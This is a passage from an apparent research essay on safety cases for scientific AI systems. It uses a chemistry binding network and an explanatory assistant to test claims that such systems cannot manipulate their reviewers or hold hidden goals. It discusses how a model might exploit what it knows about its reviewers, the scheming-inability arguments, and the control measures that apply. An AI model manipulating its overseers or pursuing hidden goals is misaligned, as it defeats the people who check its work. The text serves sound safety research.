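If training does produce a predictor with a goal, its knowledge of people would make the failure worse. It would have information about what thousands of named scientists have claimed and when they were wrong, and perhaps about which errors they tend to miss. A human-free chemistry model with the same goal would first have to learn about its reviewers, which would take time and might give its overseers a chance to notice. If predicting planners encourages a network to plan, knowledge of people could also make the failure more likely.

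Knowledge of people is dangerous even if the predictor remains disinterested, because its users have goals. A user could ask which of twelve arguments is most likely to persuade the head of Laboratory 12, and could get an honest answer. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly used a model's predictions to choose the most persuasive replies. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version should accept only factual questions and refuse any about how agents behave. That would limit what users can find out, but the knowledge would remain in the system.

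A narrow model loses little by being both disinterested and ignorant of people. A network that learns binding strengths from a fixed set of measurements receives no reward for its effects on the world, and its data contain no opinions. A model that learns from papers loses more. If the developers deleted the laboratories' names in the earlier example, and both laboratories had tested equally many molecules, every report of strong binding would have a 38 per cent chance of being right, instead of 25 or 83 per cent depending on the laboratory. Ignorance would weaken a guardrail most. Bengio and colleagues want the guardrail to prevent harms such as a system persuading its operators to switch off monitoring, which a predictor that knows nothing about persuasion could hardly anticipate.

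Developers could instead divide the work between two models. A human-free model would design molecules, and a disinterested predictor with extensive knowledge of people would check the designs and output only probabilities. If the first model had a hidden goal, it would have little knowledge of the reviewers, while a predictor with a hidden goal would have few ways to influence them. If each safeguard failed once in 100 cases, and the failures were unrelated, both would fail once in 10,000 cases.

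But some mistakes would break both safeguards. If developers reward a model when reviewers approve its work, the model learns what the reviewers like and gains a reason to provide it. If developers instead recorded the same verdicts in a later dataset, as things that chemists said, a model would learn about the reviewers without being rewarded for pleasing them.

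## Which threshold does each safety argument need?

A developer who combines a human-free model with a disinterested predictor makes several safety claims at once, and different evidence would disprove each of them. A probe that names the laboratory behind a molecule disproves the claim that the network contains no information about people, but has no bearing on whether the network has a stake in what happens. The arguments for ignorance and for disinterest come down to five claims:

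| Claim | Threshold | Test | Finding that would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system contains no information about people | Decodability | Train probes on its activations and compare them with proper baselines | A probe recovers any source variable better than the baselines do |
| Its outputs are independent of its auditor's judgement | Behavioural use of information about the auditor | Keep the task the same, change the auditor or what the system encodes about them, and count the bad designs that pass | More bad designs pass when the system has the right information about the auditor |
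| It cannot manipulate its overseers | Person-level capability, above all influence | Show overseers flawed designs with and without the system's contribution, after giving it everything it will see in use | Overseers approve clearly more flawed designs with its contribution |
| It contains no simulated persons | None of the three | No accepted test exists; researchers would have to examine how it computes its predictions | Its computation reproduces the workings of a mind in detail |
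| It has no stake in outcomes | None of the three | Examine how developers trained and selected it, and look for a pattern in its errors | Developers rewarded or selected it for the effects of its answers, or its errors serve a common aim |

### Why the claims need different thresholds

A successful probe is enough to disprove only one of the safety claims, that a system contains no information about people. That claim rules out every trace of a person, even a harmless one that the network never uses. Few useful scientific networks could meet this standard, since all 20 pathology models in the PathoROB benchmark revealed which hospital an image came from.

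Step 3 of the six-step argument set out at the start claims that the trained system contains no human model, which is more than a safety case needs. Steps 4 to 6 only require that the system can't predict what its overseers will believe, approve or miss. A developer can therefore replace step 3 with the narrower claim that the system has no information that would help it predict those things. The system could still encode a favourite ring of atoms, as long as nothing connects it to the overseers' judgement.

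A developer can defend the claim that a system is independent of its auditor in the sense that it doesn't use information about the auditor to choose its outputs. Independence can't mean zero mutual information because, as Hobson noted, good designs and competent verdicts both reflect what works. A decodability threshold is too strict for this claim, since information that affects no output can't help a bad design pass. A threshold of person-level capability is too lenient, because a network that favours the reviewers' favourite ring of atoms could spoil an audit even if it couldn't predict any one reviewer.

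Tests for manipulation need to measure whether overseers approve things they would otherwise have rejected. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes manipulation, which bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, from rational persuasion, which gives them evidence they can examine. Classifying every argument this way would be difficult, but testers can avoid having to do so by using only designs they know to be flawed. They can't replace the reviewers with a count of manipulative tricks in the system's replies, because in the DeepMind study the frequency of such tricks did not consistently predict whether the model changed people's beliefs or behaviour.

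Simulating people is a separate matter from predicting them. A system can predict people without simulating them, and could simulate a mind that resembles nobody in particular. For example, the model that predicted Supreme Court votes from a table of earlier votes contains no simulated judges. Kumar and Garrabrant argue only that modelling humans makes a morally relevant computation more likely. Person-level capability in a very large model might be a reason to look for such a computation, but researchers don't agree on what would count as one.

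How much a system knows about people doesn't show whether it has a stake in outcomes. Bengio's Scientist AI is supposed to learn as much about people as it can and still have no stake. And if developers keep whichever version of a chemistry network wins the most approvals, they have selected it for its effect on people, even if no probe can find a representation of people in it.

### Why the thresholds are not a ladder

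A system doesn't have to meet the thresholds of encoding facts about people, using those facts, and influencing someone in that order. It can encode facts about people without using them, and it can influence people without encoding facts about them. So even if every probe finds no encoded facts about people, the system isn't necessarily safe on all three counts.

A network may not use knowledge that can be decoded from it, as in Laubrock's language models, and it can use information that a linear probe misses. Influencing people requires even less knowledge of them, since personal information added very little to the persuasiveness of the models Hackenburg and colleagues tested. A system that stores nothing about a reviewer can still predict some of her views once someone pastes her papers into the prompt.

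A clean result at one threshold therefore can't replace a test of another. A developer who claims that a system cannot manipulate its overseers has to test for influence, regardless of the probe results.

### The argument for a strict test

The best reason to reject any network with decodable knowledge of people is that a probe can find this knowledge before anyone acts on the system's outputs, and without exposing reviewers to them. Testing a system after it has manipulated a reviewer is too late. A strict test would also leave a margin for stronger models and later training. In Laubrock's experiment, a little further training was enough to connect a model's answers to something it already encoded. Training couldn't connect answers to existing knowledge of people in a network that encoded none.

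The claim about timing is only partly true, because developers can check the other thresholds before any harm occurs. They can swap activations, ask a system to predict verdicts that reviewers have already given, and show volunteers flawed designs that nobody will build. These tests take more work than a probe, and testers have to think of the right misuse to test for.

The bigger cost of strictness is false alarms. Suppose that one scientific model in 50 has knowledge that would help it get bad designs past its reviewers. Suppose also that a probe for the laboratory or hospital succeeds on all of these models and on 95 per cent of the harmless ones. The chance that a model is dangerous, given that the probe succeeded, is then:

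0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.95) ≈ 0.021

The test raises the chance that the model is dangerous only from 2 to 2.1 per cent, so the developers have learned almost nothing. If a more specific test flagged all the dangerous models but only one in ten of the harmless ones, a positive result would raise the chance to 17 per cent.

An alarm that goes off for nearly every model may also lead developers to ignore it, or to train each network until the probe fails. That training may only hide the information, or it may remove some of the network's knowledge of chemistry as well.

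The strict test doesn't catch every dangerous system, though developers might accept all this if it did. A model that has learned from thousands of papers which objections reviewers raise could still pass a probe for the source of its input. The test limits how much a network reveals about where its data came from, but the developer needs a limit on how easily the network could learn to exploit its reviewers.

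The retraining test described earlier measures that more directly. Suppose the outputs start to depend on the reviewer after 5,000 verdicts, and the reviewers give 40 a week. In three months they give 520, which leaves a nearly tenfold margin. Barrett and colleagues chose a three-month period for the safety case of RobotCorp, a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent. If the company moves to a new version of the model, it has to check the case again before the agent may add code. A chemistry developer could adopt the same rule, since a larger network's outputs may start to depend on the reviewer after fewer verdicts.

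A strict threshold makes sense for a short list of variables close to the review itself, such as who will judge a proposal, what they decided last time and which sections they checked. There is no scientific reason for a binding network to encode these, so false alarms should be rare. If a probe did find one of them, that would be a good reason to stop and find out how the information got in.

### How existing inability arguments set limits

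Inability arguments in other fields set a limit on what a model can do, without requiring it to know nothing about the dangerous subject. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) worked this out for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. A developer first lists risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. It then tests the system on at least the easiest ones, on the reasoning that a system that can't help with these is unlikely to help with harder ones. In one example, a person without expert training wants to find weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.

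The proxy tasks, which stand in for real attacks, are capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver must find text hidden in a computer system. Testers base the limit on how well non-experts and trainees do without the AI, and the system must not raise a non-expert to the level of a trainee. They also try to get the system's best possible performance by adding tools, improving their prompts and training it further. Because outsiders may later get more out of the system than the testers did, Goemans and colleagues recommend a conservative limit.

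The same pattern would work for reviewers. The easiest risk model might be a common oversight, such as a hurried chemist's habit of not checking the purity of a starting material. The proxy tasks would be flawed designs that nobody intends to build. For baselines, testers could have a chemist who has never met the reviewers and a colleague who knows them well each try to get such designs approved. If the stranger succeeds with 10 designs in 100 and the colleague with 25, a limit of 15 would leave a margin below what someone who knows the reviewers can achieve.

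Goemans and colleagues identified several ways such a test can mislead. Developers have an incentive to choose tasks that their system does badly on, and a combined score may not reflect everything the system can do. An average approval rate of 8 per cent for flawed designs looks reassuring even if the system gets half of those with a hidden toxicity problem approved. Developers also can't effectively take a model offline once they have released it openly, because others have copies. Nor can they limit how many verdicts other people will train it on, so unused knowledge of reviewers is more worrying in an open model than in a system the developer controls.

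In 2025, Dassanayake and colleagues proposed a numerical standard for manipulation. For example, a developer could show with 99 per cent confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1 per cent of the time on each task. They prefer such direct tests to indirect arguments that the model lacks a necessary ability, because indirect arguments also rely on the assumption that the list of abilities covers every way to manipulate someone. For indirect arguments, they want conservative limits with a buffer for tools and further training, and they warn that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another.

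The case for a human-free system is an indirect argument of this kind. It would fail for a search system that flatters a reviewer by matching her wording, since that takes no theory of mind. A system's lack of knowledge about people is therefore a reason to expect good results from direct tests, but it can't replace them.

Excluding material about people before training still has some value as evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises safety cases for frontier AI because many of them amount to saying that developers tested a finished model and found nothing wrong. Aircraft engines, by contrast, are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, and tests such as firing birds at them are only part of the evidence. Excluding the material is a decision of this kind. It gives a reason to expect a system to fail at manipulation, whereas a test of a general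 model shows only that the model did fail.

Recent experience with a real inability argument is discouraging. Google DeepMind argued that its model could not scheme (covertly pursue goals its developers don't share) because it lacked the necessary stealth and situational awareness. Developers who write their own safety cases are prone to confirmation bias and conflicting incentives, so Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) reviewed the argument from outside in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They found that the proxy tasks only weakly confirmed that the model lacked these abilities.

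In the RobotCorp study, Barrett and colleagues list further defeaters of the DeepMind argument. The human baselines were noisy, and on two of five tasks the comparison between humans and the model reversed. Extra tools or memory might give the model an ability it lacked when tested. An AI might also succeed by a method no human would use, so a human baseline would understate the risk. They conclude that RobotCorp should drop the inability argument and rely on monitoring and other controls.

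These defeaters apply to reviewers too. A chemistry system could submit thousands of slightly different proposals, which no human chemist would have the patience to do. A baseline of human chemists would therefore be too weak unless testers gave the system as many attempts as it will get in use.

### What 300 failed attempts prove

Suppose testers give a system 300 independent chances to manipulate a reviewer, and it fails every time. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result is the one that makes the chance 5 per cent:

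(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.0099

The testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the success rate is below about 1 per cent. With no successes, the upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. If the system succeeds once in 300 attempts, the bound rises to about 1.6 per cent.

Dassanayake and colleagues suggest a much more demanding standard. Showing with 99 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent takes 4,603 trials without a success for each task. Realistic tests of manipulation need human participants. The nine studies in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* had 10,101 participants in total, which would be enough for two such tasks if each person took part once.

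The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If 30 reviewers each judge ten designs, and each reviewer either always resists the system or never does, the testers have only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound is 9.5 per cent.

A low rate may also be too high for a system in constant use. At 40 proposals a week, a system with a success rate of 1 per cent per proposal would be almost certain to succeed at least once in three months. At 0.1 per cent, the chance would still be 41 per cent:

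1 − 0.999⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.41

This is the result for a system that tries every time, which is what an inability argument has to assume.

Zero is also an unrealistic target for audits, because reviewers approve some bad designs without any manipulation. Testers therefore have to compare how often reviewers approve flawed designs after seeing a plain description and after seeing the system's version. Suppose both rates are 10 per cent. With 300 reviews in each group, testers can rule out that the system's version raises approval by more than about 4 percentage points. To rule out an increase of more than 1 point, they would need about 4,900 reviews per group.

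None of these figures applies to untested tasks. Three hundred failures to hide an exaggerated yield are not evidence about hidden toxicity, and results from volunteers may not hold for chemists. In the DeepMind study, the model's influence differed between public policy, finance and health, and between countries. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring how similar tasks are and extending results only to tasks within a certain distance, once the proxies are known to predict well. It gives explaining more than 25 per cent of the variation in new data as an example of predicting well enough. That could leave up to three-quarters of the variation unexplained, which is a lot for a safety case.

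Even excellent test results support only one part of a safety case. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, studied a fragment of the cyber template with seven parts, all of which had to be true. To be 95 per cent confident in the whole fragment, a developer would need to be 99.3 per cent confident in each part:

0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

By the same reasoning, a developer who is 95 per cent confident in each step of the six-step argument for a human-free system should be only about 74 per cent confident in its conclusion. If direct tests provide a separate argument that would justify 90 per cent confidence alone, and the two arguments fail independently, the chance that at least one is sound is about 97 per cent. But they may well not be independent. If developers use the same reviewers and the same flawed designs to check both, one mistake in the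 test could undermine both.

### A safety case for the chemistry network

The case that follows is hypothetical, and so are all its numbers. Developers use the binding network trained on molecules from 64 laboratories to rank candidate molecules, and a panel of chemists decides which ones to make. The network takes in structures and outputs binding strengths. For three months its weights stay fixed, and nobody trains it on the chemists' verdicts. Testers then report three results:

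- A linear probe names the right laboratory for 60 per cent of new molecules. A classifier that receives only each molecule's weight and number of rings manages 15 per cent.
- When the testers change the encoded laboratory from 12 to 40, predicted binding falls clearly. Equally large changes in random directions have little effect.
- A classifier trained on the network's activations and 2,000 past verdicts predicts 400 new verdicts with 62 per cent accuracy. A classifier that receives only each molecule's weight and cost does equally well.

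The probe's success refutes the claim that the network contains no information about people, so the developers have to withdraw that claim and acknowledge that the network encodes where molecules come from. This weakens the safety case only slightly, because the rest of it can rely on the narrower claim about the overseers' judgement.

The change in predicted binding shows that the network uses information about the laboratory, but not that it uses information about its auditors. It would rank the molecules the same way for a different panel of auditors. The claim of independence therefore holds in the sense that the network doesn't tailor its outputs to its auditors.

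However, the network and the reviewers may also make the same mistakes because they learned from the same papers. Laboratory 12 publishes mostly its successes, so the network overrates molecules in the laboratory's style, and chemists who have read the same papers may overrate them too. Suppose 20 of the 100 highest-ranked molecules don't bind. Reviewers without this bias would reject 14 of the 20, but reviewers who share it would reject only 8. The audit is then much weaker, even though the network has no information about any reviewer.

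Neither a probe nor a test of the reviewers' influence on the network would reveal this problem. The developers can find it by making a random sample of molecules, including some that the reviewers rejected, and measuring how well they bind. If the bias is there, they can add Laboratory 12's unpublished failures to the training data.

The claim that the network cannot manipulate its overseers also holds, within limits. The network can't make arguments, and its activations gave no detectable advantage in predicting verdicts. With 400 verdicts, each accuracy figure could be off by about 5 percentage points, so a small advantage remains possible. The developers should report how many times they revised the network after the panel rejected its suggestions, because repeated revision can select for flaws that reviewers don't notice. The claim covers only this version of the network, so the developers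 have to test it again if they start training it on verdicts.

There is no reason to think the network contains simulated persons, because a record of laboratories' habits is nothing like a working model of a mind. The developers can't prove this with a test, but a reasonable reader would probably accept it.

None of the three results is evidence about whether the network has a stake in outcomes. To support the claim that it has none, the developers have to produce their training records. The claim is plausible if they trained the network only on a fixed set of measured binding strengths and chose the final version by its accuracy on held-out measurements. They can't make it if they tried ten versions and kept the one whose suggestions the panel liked best.

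### When the model reads papers and converses

Suppose the developers connect the network to an assistant trained on chemistry papers. The assistant explains each suggestion and answers the reviewers' questions. The three test results are still true of the binding network, but they no longer support a safety case for the whole system.

The claim that the system doesn't use information about its auditors needs a new test, because the assistant sees the reviewers' questions and may see their papers and earlier comments. Testers should repeat the earlier comparison of two reviewers with only flawed designs, and give the assistant each reviewer's papers and comments. If each reviewer approves more of the flawed designs written for them than of those written for the other, the claim is false.

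The claim about manipulation is most at risk. In another hypothetical test, reviewers approve 30 of 300 flawed designs when given a plain description, and 57 of 300 comparable designs when given the assistant's explanations. The increase is 9 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6 points. This defeats the claim that the system cannot manipulate its overseers, even if the assistant can't name any reviewer and predicts their verdicts no better than the network did.

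The assistant's training may also undermine the claim about stakes. Developers will want helpful explanations, and the obvious way to get them is to train the assistant on chemists' ratings. That rewards the assistant for its effect on the people who are supposed to check its work. The developers could instead reward explanations that lead chemists to predict measured binding correctly. This would still reward an effect on people, so the developers couldn't claim that the assistant is disinterested, but it would favour explanations that leave chemists better informed.

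It also becomes harder to judge whether the assistant contains simulated persons, because it has learned from thousands of people arguing with one another. Nothing suggests that it reproduces any of their minds in detail, but the developers can no longer cite narrow inputs and outputs as evidence that it doesn't.

Without the inability argument, the developers need controls that work even if the assistant is persuasive. Dassanayake and colleagues describe three kinds: detecting manipulation in conversations, controlling what information reaches people and in what form, and making people and systems harder to manipulate. A simple version of the second could have the chemists record a verdict based on the structure, the predicted binding and the available measurements before they read the assistant's explanation. If a chemist then wanted to change a rejection to an approval, a colleague who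 hadn't read the explanation would have to agree.
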